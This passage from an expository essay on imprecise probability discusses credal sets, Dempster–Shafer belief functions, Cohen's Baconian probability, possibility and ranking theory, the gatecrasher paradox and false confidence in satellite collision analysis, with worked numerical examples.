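Someone who relies only on these records can therefore give "windy and wet" a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.6. Its negation has a lower probability of 0.4, so the two lower probabilities sum to 0.6. Using a single probability function means choosing one value for "windy and wet". Choosing 0.36, for example, treats wind and rain as independent, which the records don't support.

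In an example from Walley, a person tosses a fair coin, then either tosses it again or places it by hand to match or oppose the first result. If heads has a probability of 1/2 each time but we know nothing about how the results are related, the probability of two heads can be anything from 0 to 1/2. A personalist could average over the possible ways of placing the coin, but would have to invent the weights. This seems a better argument than the one about decimals, because the range comes from the evidence and simple arithmetic.

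### Divided groups

Levi argues that credal sets also represent disagreement better than averages do. Suppose two advisers agree that droughts in Spain and Chile are independent, but one gives each drought a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities that both droughts occur are then 1/9 and 4/9. Averaging gives each drought a probability of 1/2 and both together 5/18. But independence would require 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the average implies a connection between the droughts that neither adviser believes in. A set containing the two advisers' probability functions preserves their disagreement and their agreement about independence.

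Averaging can also fail when the members want different things. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that if two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no compromise between them that uses one probability function and one utility function preserves every preference they share.

A personalist can accept all this and reply that a committee is not a believer, so each adviser should still have exact credences. Levi answers that one person can be torn between opinions in the same way. He also argues in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* that people need indeterminate probabilities to defend a change in their prior probabilities without begging the question. This is plausible, because someone who compares two sets of priors by the standards of one of them has already taken a side.

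Levi requires a credal set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, because he regards each average as a possible way to resolve the conflict among them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* notes, such averages may not preserve independence that holds under all the original functions. The independence argument in the example of the advisers therefore supports sets in general more than it supports Levi's convex ones.

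### A hidden number, or no number

*Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (Levi, 1985) distinguishes two things a credal set can represent, imprecision and indeterminacy. Most later writers use "imprecise" for both.

Under imprecision, the person has an exact credence, or is committed to having one, but nobody can measure it exactly. The set lists hypotheses about this credence, only one of which is correct. Levi uses the statistician I. J. Good's metaphor of an exact credence inside a black box. Under indeterminacy, there is no exact credence to find, and the person may use any function in the set to calculate expected values. In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) compares imprecision to weighing a marble on a poor scale and indeterminacy to weighing a cloud, which has no definite edge.

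Only indeterminacy, the absence of a single exact credence, conflicts with personalism. If the bent coin's owner has a hidden credence of 0.52 in heads, the hidden credence in tails is 0.48, and the complement rule holds even though the owner can report only a range.

This distinction matters for the reply that exact credences are an ideal. People have limited memory, computing power and knowledge of their own minds, so a personalist can say that people have exact credences without knowing them, or that they should have them but fall short. Levi accepts that such failures are no special objection to exact credences, because people would sometimes fail to meet any useful standard. But he denies that the failures explain every refusal to give a number. He thinks that even superhuman reasoners should not always have exact credences, and that someone may refuse because of "a very clear and cool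 judgment" that the evidence does not justify one.

Kaplan similarly objects that exactness is the wrong ideal for someone with poor evidence. The bent coin's owner could have perfect self-knowledge and unlimited computing power and still know only that the chance is between 0.4 and 0.7. The appeal to idealisation therefore answers Clifton's point about decimals better than it answers Levi, unless the personalist can also explain how an ideal reasoner gets from the factory's records to one number. One of Clifton's readers suggested that the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish, would largely explain this step. But the ice example shows that this principle can give different answers when the same problem is described differently.

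### Permission or duty

Some defenders of credal sets think rationality permits imprecise beliefs, and others think it sometimes requires them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held the first view. He did not think rational people always need exact probabilities, but he was happy to adopt an even distribution as an exact description of his own uncertainty. Kaplan thinks that someone who does this on poor evidence is not "giving evidence its due".

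The case for permitting sets of probabilities is much stronger than the case for requiring them. Permission is enough to refute the claim that every rational person must have one number per event. A requirement would also imply that someone who gives the bent coin a credence of 0.55 in heads has made a mistake, although the records do not exclude a chance of 0.55. Defending the requirement therefore takes a principle that connects evidence to credence, such as Scott Sturgeon's claim that exact evidence calls for exact attitudes and fuzzy evidence for fuzzy ones. Lyon finds this principle very plausible but knows of no argument for or against it. In 2012 Miriam Schoenfield defended almost the opposite position, that evidence always supports an exact credence but that people with limited computing power need not have one.

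### Two exact endpoints

The most awkward objection to credal sets is that an interval replaces one exact number with two. If a credence of 0.55 in rain is falsely precise, so are the endpoints of a range from 0.4 to 0.7, since nothing seems to make that range better than 0.39 to 0.71. Rinard compares this to the vagueness of colour words. Just as no shade on the spectrum is the first that is no longer definitely red, no number is the lowest that might be a person's credence. Giving the functions in the set different degrees of membership leaves the same problem, because some number must still be the lowest with a degree above zero.

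The objection does not apply to every range. The limits of 0.2 and 0.6 for a windy and wet day follow from the records, and so do the limits for the bent coin. But Lyon argues that such cases are rare outside philosophers' examples, because most evidence is vague. If a friend says "about" 30 of the 100 balls in an urn are black and the others are red or blue, the highest reasonable credence in blue can only be given as "about 0.7".

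Walley denies that two limits demand "twice as much precision" as one number. Historians can place Aristotle's life between 400 and 300 BC without claiming that these are the tightest limits, and no single date could represent his whole life. Rinard similarly takes a range of 0.4 to 0.7 to mean only that the person's credence is definitely not outside it, which leaves open what is true inside it. Several ranges can then be correct for the same person, some more informative than others. The drawback is that perhaps no formal description of a belief can be both fully accurate and as specific as possible.

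Another response is to treat the range as a simplified model. David Christensen compares it to giving the latitudes of the two ends of Lake Champlain. The lake has no exact ends, but the two figures describe it much better than a single latitude in the middle would. Patrick Maher replied that some beliefs, such as those about intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy, are far vaguer than the edges of a lake, and that a single number is simpler and likely to be more useful. Lyon thinks the two models can be combined, with a number for the centre of a belief and a range for its spread.

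The online essay *Should you go with your best guess?* concedes that the limits of a credal set are partly arbitrary but holds that a single number is more arbitrary. We can illustrate this with the machine from the small-improvement test, which draws a number from 1 to 1,000. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.55 in rain must rank rain against "400 or lower", "401 or lower" and every other such event. If the evidence leaves everything between about 0.4 and 0.7 open, it doesn't support around 300 of these rankings. Someone with the range from 0.4 to 0.7 leaves those events unranked against rain and makes arbitrary choices only near the two ends.

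The reasons for replacing an exact number with a set of probabilities might also justify replacing an exact set with a set of sets. Jon Williamson argues that it is better to stop at one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model should be only as complex as its purpose requires. For example, we can ignore the moon when calculating the path of a cannonball, but not when predicting the tides. On this view, a set is worth using when a person needs to represent suspended judgement, and a further layer usually adds nothing useful.

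Weighting the functions in the set to remove its sharp edges would in effect replace the set with a single probability function. If all the chances of heads from 0.4 to 0.7 get equal weight, the average probability is 0.55 for heads and 0.45 for tails. A person who bases every choice on these averages acts exactly as if they had a single credence, and the complement rule holds again.

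## Belief functions: separate support for an event and its negation

A belief function measures how far the evidence supports each claim. It replaces the many probability functions of a credal set with a single function that need not be additive. The idea goes back to Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* (The Art of Conjecturing), published posthumously in 1713.

### Bernoulli's parts of certainty

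Bernoulli defined probability as a degree of certainty, which differs from certainty as a part differs from the whole. Arguments determine how large the part is. *On the Law of Large Numbers* (Bernoulli, 2005), an English translation of the last part of the book, includes the example of a stabbing in a brawling crowd. Reliable witnesses saw that the killer wore a black cloak, and Gracchus is one of four men who wore one. Bernoulli calls this a mixed argument because it proves Gracchus guilty in one case and innocent in the other three. It gives guilt 1/4 of certainty and innocence 3/4.

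Gracchus then turns pale under questioning. If a guilty conscience made him pale, he is the killer, but if something else did, he could be guilty or innocent. Bernoulli calls this a pure argument. If a guilty conscience explains such pallor in three cases out of ten, the argument gives 3/10 support to guilt and no support to innocence.

An argument may also fail to arise. Suppose there is only a 0.8 chance that the witnesses saw the cloak properly. The cloak then gives guilt 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 and innocence 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6, which sum to 0.8. Bernoulli never remarks that such numbers fail to sum to 1. Shafer makes the point explicit in a 1978 essay, which Yager and Liu (2007) reprint in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*. *The Force of Proof by Which any Argument Prevails* (2018) presents a modern theory with a similar distinction, between uncertainty about an argument's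 premises and uncertainty in the inference itself.

Pure arguments for the same conclusion leave it unproved only if all of them fail. If the pallor has a force of 0.3 and a bloodstained knife has a force of 0.5, their combined force for guilt is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Bernoulli had no good way to combine pure arguments on opposite sides. He weighed each side separately and accepted that a thing might have 2/3 of certainty while its contrary had 3/4. These sum to 17/12, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that both are parts of one whole.

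Johann Heinrich Lambert, a Swiss mathematician and philosopher, corrected and extended Bernoulli's rules in his *Neues Organon* of 1764. He explicitly recognised that the probabilities of a claim and its denial might not sum to 1, and tried to explain why.

Additive probability nevertheless displaced these ideas. Shafer writes in *The Significance of Jacob Bernoulli's Ars Conjectandi for the Philosophy of Probability* that Bernoulli's successors adopted the word "probability" but not his rules for combining arguments. In Abraham De Moivre's *Doctrine of Chances* (1718), a probability is a ratio of equally likely cases, and such ratios add. Bernoulli's own law of large numbers, which connects probabilities with observed frequencies, also favored additive probability. He meant it as a way to weigh individual arguments by experience, but it encouraged people to think of every probability as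 something like a frequency. Pierre-Simon Laplace later developed Bayesian rules for combining testimony, which replaced the older ones. None of this refuted the idea that evidence can support a claim without the remaining certainty going to its denial, although Bernoulli's treatment of opposing arguments needed repair.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

The modern theory began with the American statistician Arthur Dempster, who studied upper and lower probabilities in the 1960s. Shafer turned this work into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book, and the result is known as Dempster–Shafer theory.

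The theory starts with a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. A person divides a total mass of 1 among sets of these possibilities, with none on the empty set. The mass on a set represents evidence that the truth is in the set, but not evidence for any particular member. If all the mass is on single possibilities, the result is an ordinary probability function.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, uses a crime with six suspects: three women, Alice, Carol and Edwina, and three men, Bob, Dave and Frank. Suppose the evidence puts a mass of 0.5 on Alice, 0.3 on the set of women and 0.2 on the set of all six suspects. Writing m(B) for the mass on a set B, we define two numbers for every claim A:

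- **Belief:** Bel(A) is the sum of m(B) over all sets B that lie wholly inside A.
- **Plausibility:** Pl(A) is the sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A.

| Claim | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Alice did it | 0.5 | 1 |
| Carol did it | 0 | 0.5 |
| A woman did it | 0.8 | 1 |
| A man did it | 0 | 0.2 |

The complement rule fails, because the beliefs in "a woman" and "a man" sum to 0.8. The other 0.2 supports neither. Additivity also fails among the women, whose separate beliefs sum to 0.5 although the belief in "a woman" is 0.8. In place of the complement rule, the theory has

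Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not-A),

since every set with some mass either overlaps A or lies wholly inside not-A. Upper and lower probabilities have the same relationship, and belief and plausibility are in fact the bounds of a credal set. We get its members by dividing the mass on each set among the possibilities in that set in every way we can. Shafer nevertheless treats belief as a direct measure of support, and not as a limit on some unknown probability.

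A belief of 0 in a claim can mean either that someone has no evidence about it or that they know it is false. Someone who knows nothing about a coin has no evidence that it will land tails, so their belief in tails is 0. After they see it land heads, their belief in tails is still 0. A referee raised this case as an objection to Smith, who replied that the person never gained any evidence for tails, and that their belief in heads rose from 0 to 1. This is a fair reply, but it means that distinguishing ignorance from refutation requires knowing the belief in a claim's negation as well as the belief in the claim.

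### Two witnesses who disagree

Suppose a witness who is reliable with probability 0.8 says that A is true. If the witness is reliable, A is true. If not, the testimony is no evidence either way, and A may be true or false. The testimony therefore puts a mass of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on the set containing both A and not-A, so the belief in A is 0.8 and the belief in not-A is 0. Dempster's rule combines separate bodies of evidence, such as this testimony and that of an independent witness.

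A second witness, who is reliable with probability 0.7, says not-A. If the two witnesses' reliabilities are independent, we can multiply the probabilities.

| | Second witness reliable (0.7) | Second witness unreliable (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **First witness reliable (0.8)** | Impossible: 0.56 | A: 0.24 |
| **First witness unreliable (0.2)** | Not-A: 0.14 | Either: 0.06 |

The witnesses contradict each other, so they cannot both be reliable. Dempster's rule discards the 0.56 and divides the other products by their total, 0.44, so that they sum to 1 again:

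belief in A = 0.24 / 0.44 ≈ 0.55

belief in not-A = 0.14 / 0.44 ≈ 0.32

uncommitted = 0.06 / 0.44 ≈ 0.14.

To combine two bodies of evidence, we multiply each mass from one by each mass from the other and assign the product to the intersection of their two sets. If K is the sum of the products for pairs of sets that don't overlap, we divide each remaining product by 1 − K.

If both witnesses had said A, the belief in A would have been 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94. The English cleric George Hooper published this rule for agreeing witnesses in the late seventeenth century. The general rule also corrects Bernoulli's case of 2/3 against 3/4. The conflict K is 1/2, and the combined beliefs are 1/3 and 1/2, with 1/6 uncommitted.

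A Bayesian needs two further numbers to deal with the witnesses: the probability p of A before anyone speaks, and the probability that an unreliable witness says A. Suppose an unreliable witness answers by tossing a fair coin. If A is true, the first witness says A with probability 0.9 and the second says not-A with probability 0.15. If A is false, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.85. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of A after both statements is

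0.135p / (0.135p + 0.085(1 − p)).

This is about 0.61 if p is 0.5, but 0.15 if p is 0.1 and 0.93 if p is 0.9. Dempster's rule doesn't use p, which is attractive when nobody has a basis for choosing it, but leaving p out is a mistake when there is a basis. If A happens on one day in ten, for example, a belief of 0.55 is too high. We can add this base rate as a third body of evidence, with a mass of 0.1 on A and 0.9 on not-A. The rule then gives A about 0.14, close to the Bayesian's 0.15.

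### Conflict and independence

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised the most famous objection to Dempster's rule. One doctor gives a patient's illness a 0.99 chance of being meningitis and a 0.01 chance of being a brain tumour. Another gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The rule multiplies the doctors' numbers and keeps only the diagnosis they both allow, a tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. It then divides by the total that remains, also 0.0001, so the belief in a tumour becomes 1, although both doctors considered it very unlikely.

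A Bayesian who starts with equal probabilities for the three illnesses and treats the two opinions as independent evidence also becomes certain of a tumour, because each doctor has ruled out the other's favoured diagnosis. Dropping additivity therefore does not cause this result. Shafer's 1976 book includes a remedy, discounting, which moves some of a source's mass to the set of all possibilities in case the source is unreliable. If each doctor's opinion has a 10% chance of being unreliable, the combined beliefs are about 0.47 for meningitis, 0.47 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour.

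The Belgian researcher Philippe Smets preferred to leave the conflicting mass on the empty set rather than divide by 1 − K. The mass left there measures how badly the sources disagree. It is 0.56 for the two witnesses and 0.9999 for the two doctors, a clear sign that the combined result should not be trusted.

Dependence between pieces of evidence is a more serious difficulty. Suppose two newspapers, each reliable with probability 0.8, report the same event. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.96, but if both relied on the same reporter, the second report adds nothing and the belief should stay at 0.8.

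Bernoulli warned about a related mistake. Suppose the witnesses to the stabbing also saw that the killer had red hair, and that Gracchus and two others have red hair, but none of the other men in black does. Gracchus must then be the killer, since nobody else fits both descriptions. But if we treat the cloak and the hair as separate arguments, with odds of guilt of 1 to 3 and 1 to 2, the combined odds are 1 to 6. Dempster's rule leads to the same mistake if the list of possibilities contains only "Gracchus" and "someone else". If the list names every man, the rule gives the right answer, because Gracchus is the only man in black with red hair. Shafer therefore requires a list detailed enough to show how the pieces of evidence interact, as well as evidence from distinct sources.

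Critics replied that Shafer gave no test for independence. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out that Bayesian theory at least has methods for deciding whether independence holds. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016), Shafer answers that Bayesians rely on the same kind of judgement. When they learn B and change their probability for A to P(A and B)/P(B), they assume that how they learned B has no bearing of its own on A, and they cannot use the formula to check this assumption.

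Shafer is right that both theories need a judgement that no formula can supply. But a Bayesian who decides that two reports are dependent can express this with a conditional probability, such as the chance of the second report given the first. Dempster's rule cannot use such a number, so its user has to reorganise the evidence into independent parts, which may be hard. In their foreword to Yager and Liu's 2007 collection, Dempster and Shafer acknowledged that people were still asking, as they had in the 1980s, how to recognise independent evidence and what to do without it.

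### What the numbers mean, and how to bet with them

Personalists can explain a credence of 0.8 by comparing it with the chance of drawing a black ball from an urn in which 80% of the balls are black. Shafer instead compares a degree of belief with the support given by a message in a randomly chosen code. We see the coded message and know that there is a 0.8 chance that the sender used a code in which it means "A", and a 0.2 chance that the code was one in which it carries no information about A. Evidence as strong as this message gives A a degree of belief of 0.8.

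The comparison assumes that we keep the same probabilities for the codes after seeing the message. For witnesses, this means that their testimony does not change our view of their reliability unless it conflicts with other evidence. A Bayesian will object that a report of a very improbable event is itself a reason to doubt the witness. Shafer regards both his theory and the Bayesian theory as tools for building arguments, which may or may not be persuasive in a particular case. He does not claim that rationality requires his theory.

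It is also unclear how to act on a belief of 0.55 in A and 0.32 in not-A. Someone who treated these as fair prices for £1 bets would be open to a Dutch book, because they would sell both bets for a total of 87p and then owe £1 whatever happened. The numbers are safe as buying prices, and some early reviewers read belief functions that way. Shafer replied that this leads to a different theory, which Walley later developed. In 1982 Shafer drafted his own account of decisions, but he did not publish it until 2016. It scores actions by the goals they achieve and describes those goals in no more detail than the beliefs.

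Smets proposed using belief functions for reasoning and converting them to probabilities only when a person has to bet. The conversion divides the mass on each set equally among its members. For the two witnesses, half of the uncommitted mass goes to A and half to not-A, so A gets a probability of 0.61 and not-A gets 0.39. These probabilities obey the complement rule, so a trader cannot use them to make a Dutch book. In this case they also match the Bayesian's answer for a prior of 0.5.

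In Smets's account, two people who would make the same bet now can bet differently after hearing the same evidence, because their belief functions differ. Suppose one person knows nothing about A and another knows that a fair coin decides it. Both will pay 50p for a ticket worth £1 if A is true. Then a witness who is reliable with probability 0.8 says that A is true. The first person now has a belief of 0.8 in A, with 0.2 uncommitted, and will pay 90p. The second combines the testimony with masses of 0.5 on A and 0.5 on not-A, and will pay only about 83p.

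The conversion's weakness is that the probabilities it produces by equal division depend on how we list the possibilities. In the urn with thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow, a mass of 2/3 lies on the set of blue and yellow, so blue gets a probability of 1/3. If we list light yellow and dark yellow separately, blue gets 2/9. The principle of indifference has the same problem. Smets doesn't use that principle to measure evidence, but the conversion uses it whenever someone has to name a price for a bet.

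### Are belief functions better than credal sets?

Smith agrees with defenders of credal sets that beliefs should respect the evidence, but he argues that belief functions achieve this better. Belief functions are simpler, since a person with no evidence puts all their mass on the full set of possibilities, while their credal set would contain infinitely many probability functions. He also thinks that defenders of credal sets assume without argument that the model must keep probability functions, and that they call some evidence vague when it is only unspecific. If a reliable source says that a woman committed the crime, this is definite evidence about the women as a group but no evidence about Alice in particular. Similarly, a parent who hears that some pupil at a school was caught smoking has no grounds for accusing their own child.

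In Smith's main example, a detective hears a woman's voice on a recording that has a 10% chance of being from the crime scene. If it is, a woman committed the crime, and if it is not, the detective has learned nothing. Her belief in "a woman" rises from 0 to 0.1 and her belief in "a man" stays at 0. If she had learned instead that a gang chose between a woman and a man by tossing a coin with a 10% chance of heads, with heads meaning the woman, her beliefs would be 0.1 in "a woman" and 0.9 in "a man". Smith argues that credal sets cannot represent the first kind of change, because any change in the range for a claim produces a mirror-image change in the range for its negation.

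The example supports a weaker conclusion than this. The recording also lowers the plausibility of "a man" from 1 to 0.9, and a credal set gives the same lower and upper values. The two theories differ only over whether the upper value is part of the detective's degree of belief. Smith notes that a defender of credal sets could count only the lower values, but replies that the defender would then have no use for the rest of the set.

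Sometimes, though, the rest of the set is needed. The harbour records described earlier show that 60% of days are windy and 60% are wet, but not how often a day is both. A belief function that matches them must have a belief of 0.6 in "windy" and 0.4 in "not windy". These sum to 1, so all the mass must be on sets of days that are entirely windy or entirely not windy. Likewise, each of these sets must be entirely wet or entirely dry. Each part of the mass therefore belongs to one exact combination, such as "windy and wet", and the belief function is an ordinary probability function. It must assign "windy and wet" a single number, although the records are consistent with anything from 0.2 to 0.6. Combining the two records with Dempster's rule gives 0.36, but only by assuming that wind and rain are independent. Belief functions are simpler than credal sets partly because they cannot represent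 this kind of ignorance, which a credal set handles easily.

Smith also argues that updating on evidence works better with belief functions than with credal sets. Belief functions avoid dilation, in which a credal set widens whichever way an observation turns out, and cases in which evidence fails to narrow a credal set. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, a test tube contains chemical X or chemical Y, and nobody knows how common either is. After a test with 90% accuracy reports X, a credal set that started with every possible probability for X still has the full range, while Smith's belief function puts 0.9 on X and leaves 0.1 uncommitted.

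The uncommitted 0.1 seems to be a mistake. If the test wrongly reports X, the tube contains Y, so by Smith's reasoning about the gang's coin, the 0.1 should go to Y. That is easy to correct, but the 0.9 is also open to question. If only one tube in a hundred contains X, reports of X are correct only about 8% of the time, and someone who knows nothing about the tubes cannot rule this out. But the test is right nine times in ten however common X is, so a person who always bets on the reported chemical will win 90% of their bets. Before anyone sees the result, this supports a belief of 0.9 that the test is right. To keep the same number after a report of X, Smith has to assume that the report is no evidence about whether the test has worked.

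## Scales on which an event and its negation can both score zero

Support under a belief function is still a sum of masses. L. Jonathan Cohen's inductive probability, possibility theory and Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory replace addition with a maximum or a minimum. In these three theories, if a claim has positive support, its negation has none, and when nothing supports either, both score zero.

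### Inductive probability

Cohen, a British philosopher, measured the support for a rule by the severity of the tests it has passed. As Isaac Levi explains in his memoir *Laurence Jonathan Cohen* (British Academy, 2008), investigators list the factors that might make the rule fail, in order of importance, and then test the rule while varying more and more of them.

Suppose the rule that a sharp fall in the barometer brings rain within a day is tested at four levels: in ordinary conditions, in every season, then also at different altitudes, and finally also at different distances from the sea. If the rule has passed only the first two levels, its support is 2/4. After a sharp fall, rain then has an inductive probability of 2/4 and no rain has 0. The 2/4 grades how well the rule has done in testing, not how often it rains, so the negation does not receive the remaining 2/4. If the barometer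 is steady and no tested rule applies, rain and no rain both have 0.

The rule for negation follows from Cohen's rule for conjunctions, which gives "A and B" the lower of the two separate values. Since A and not-A cannot both be true,

min(value of A, value of not-A) = value of "A and not-A" = 0.

At least one of the two values must therefore be 0, and nothing prevents both from being 0.

Cohen called this kind of probability Baconian, after Francis Bacon, and the ordinary kind Pascalian. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 will lose" has an ordinary probability of 0.999, and so does the same claim about every other ticket. If 0.999 is enough to accept a claim, a person who also accepts whatever follows from their beliefs must conclude that no ticket will win. On Cohen's scale, "ticket 1 will win" and "ticket 1 will lose" both have probability 0, so the person suspends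 judgement about every ticket. When claims have positive Baconian probability, the minimum rule makes accepting them all as safe as accepting the weakest one.

### Possibility and necessity

Possibility theory grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's work on vague words, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed it in the 1980s. It gives each outcome a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, with at least one outcome at 1. The possibility of a claim is the highest value among the outcomes that make it true, and its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of its negation:

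Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

N(A) = 1 − Π(not-A).

Suppose a courier promises to deliver a parcel "around Wednesday", and we rate the possibility of each day by how well it fits that description. Wednesday gets 1, Tuesday and Thursday get 0.6, and Monday and Friday get 0.2.

| Claim | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 1 | 0.4 |
| Not Wednesday | 0.6 | 0 |
| Not Monday | 1 | 0.8 |
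| Monday | 0.2 | 0 |

"Wednesday" and "not Monday" both have a possibility of 1, but "not Wednesday" has 0.6 and "Monday" has 0.2, so the possibility of a claim does not determine the possibility of its negation. At least one of A and not-A must have a possibility of 1, because one of them contains the outcome with the value 1. The other therefore has a necessity of 0. If the courier had promised only to come some time that week, every day would have a possibility of 1, and "Wednesday" and "not Wednesday" would both have a necessity of 0.

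Necessity is a special case of a belief function in which the sets that carry mass are nested. It can represent a vague promise, but not the evidence of two witnesses who contradict each other, because it never gives both an event and its negation a score above zero.

### Ranks of disbelief

The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced ranking theory in 1983. A rank is a whole number, or infinity, that measures how firmly a person disbelieves a claim. A claim the person does not disbelieve has rank 0, and an impossible one has infinite rank. The rank of "A or B" is the lower of the two separate ranks. "A or not-A" is certain and has rank 0, so at least one of A and not-A must have rank 0, and both do when the person suspends judgement.

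Ranks behave like orders of magnitude. Suppose a claim of rank 2 has a probability of one in a million and a claim of rank 3 has a probability of one in a billion. The probabilities sum to 0.000001001, which is almost the same as the larger one, so the claim that one or the other is true has rank 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* (2008) notes that Spohn's ranks have the same structure as the degrees of "potential surprise" that the economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed in the 1940s, but Shackle had no satisfactory account of how they change with new evidence.

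Spohn also combines the ranks of a claim and its negation into one two-sided rank. Writing κ for the rank of disbelief,

τ(A) = κ(not-A) − κ(A).

If someone gives rain rank 0 and no rain rank 3, rain has a two-sided rank of 3 and no rain has −3. In general τ(not-A) = −τ(A), so the value for a claim fixes the value for its negation, as it does for probabilities under the complement rule. Ranking theory's advantage over probability is its midpoint. Someone with no idea about the colour of a marble can give a two-sided rank of 0 to red, blue and yellow, and also to every pair of colours, but could not give all of these a probability of 0.5.

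The drawback of these scales is that they ignore how many possibilities an event includes. In the lottery with 1,000 tickets, the person would like to disbelieve that ticket 1 will win, and to treat every other ticket the same way. But if every ticket has rank 1 or more, the minimum rule gives "some ticket will win" a rank of at least 1 too, so the person disbelieves something they know to be true. Treating the tickets alike therefore requires giving them all rank 0. Winning with 999 tickets then has the same rank as winning with one, a result no ticket buyer would accept.

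In *What I Disbelieve*, Go and Anderson (2026) asked people to give ranks of disbelief in six experiments. Participants avoided disbelieving both a claim and its negation in every task except a lottery. They did not follow the minimum rule, which gives "A or B" the lower of the two ranks. In the first experiment, the median rank for meeting someone from Quebec who speaks only Spanish was 5, and for someone who speaks only Urdu it was 10. The rule requires 5 for "Spanish or Urdu", but the median answer was 8. This suggests that people do not already follow the rule, though it does not show that the rule is a bad norm.

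### The gatecrashers

Cohen thought that courts already reason with inductive probability. His book *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) describes a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether a particular spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501. In a civil case the organisers need only show that their claim is more probable than not, so they should win against A. They should also win against every other spectator, and could collect 1,000 admission fees when 499 people had already paid.

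Cohen blames the complement rule for this result. If the two sides' probabilities must sum to 1, the litigants are "dividing a determinate quantity of case-merit", and any weakness in the defence automatically strengthens the claim against it. A defendant also cannot have an equally good case in two lawsuits if the plaintiff's case is better in one. Cohen would rather compare the strength of two separate cases. The head count does not test any rule connecting A with failure to pay, so "A paid" and "A did not pay" both score 0 on his scale, and the organisers lose because they have not proved their claim.

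Some judges have reasoned similarly. In a 1940 Massachusetts case, the judge said that the evidence must produce an "actual belief" in the claim. If coloured cars outnumber black ones among this year's models, for example, that does not prove that an undescribed new car is coloured.

Defenders of ordinary probability can change what the organisers have to prove. In 1986 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a court needs individualised evidence, which has a suitable causal connection with what the defendant did. A witness who saw A climb the fence would provide this, because A's climbing caused the sighting. Once the court has such evidence, it can still ask how probable the claim is. But a court's trust in witnesses rests partly on how often witnesses are right, so it is not easy to say why one kind of statistic is acceptable and the other is not.

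Another response, defended in one form by the legal scholar Dale Nance, is to require more evidence before comparing the probabilities at all. This fits many real cases, where organisers could have issued tickets or called a gatekeeper to testify, and their failure to do so may be a reason to doubt them. It works less well for the case as Cohen describes it, in which no further evidence exists.

A court could instead keep using the probability but change the award. If each spectator paid 50.1% of the admission fee, the organisers would receive 501 fees, exactly what they lost. This removes the absurd total, but the 499 people who had already paid would each pay about half the fee again.

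The example doesn't seem to show that the complement rule is at fault. A belief function based on the same head count would normally give 0.501 to "A did not pay" and 0.499 to "A paid", as Bernoulli did with the men in black cloaks, so dropping the complement rule is not enough to acquit A. Cohen gets his result by refusing to treat a proportion as support, and he would have to refuse even if only one of the 1,000 spectators had paid.

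### Safe because nobody knows

A more recent argument against additivity comes from statistics. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017; published in a journal in 2019) starts from the problem of deciding when a satellite should move to avoid a collision.

Suppose the best estimate is that two satellites will hit each other exactly. They collide if their centres pass within 20 m, and the tracking error has a standard deviation of 200 m in each of two directions. The usual calculation treats all relative positions as equally likely before the tracking data arrive. The posterior, which is the probability distribution after the data arrive, is then a bell-shaped hill centred on the estimate. If r is the collision radius and σ the tracking error,

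P(collision) = 1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²) = 1 − exp(−0.005) ≈ 0.5%.

By the complement rule, the probability of no collision is 99.5%. Any other estimate would give a higher probability, so with tracking this poor the analyst will always be at least 99.5% sure that the satellites will miss, even when they are about to collide. This minimum rises as tracking gets worse.

| Tracking error in each direction | Probability of collision | Probability of no collision |
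|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 86% | 14% |
| 20 m | 39% | 61% |
| 200 m | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 2,000 m | 0.005% | 99.995% |

Balch, Martin and Ferson proved that every additive posterior with a bounded density has a similar problem, which they call false confidence. Whatever the true value of the unknown quantity, there is some false claim to which the posterior gives a probability of at least 99% in at least 95% of the data sets that could arise. The same is true for any other pair of percentages below 100%.

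The proof uses a small region around the true value. If the region is small enough, the posterior will almost always assign it very little probability. By the complement rule, the posterior then assigns a probability close to 1 to the false claim that the value lies outside the region.

A commenter on the forum post *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* compares the proof to drawing a small circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would reasonably have been almost certain that the bullet would land outside that circle. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, agree that such false claims are not worrying in themselves, but show that the regions need not be small. In one of their examples, the unknown quantity is a product of two numbers whose true value is 10. With one observation for each number, the posterior almost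 never gives more than half its probability to the range from 4 to 16. A person who accepted whatever was more probable than not would nearly always conclude, wrongly, that the value lay outside that range.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can say that 0.5% is the right probability of a collision. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare the satellites with two cars in a large car park. If we know only that both cars are somewhere in it, they are probably not next to each other, because few arrangements put them side by side, even though we haven't learned that they are far apart.

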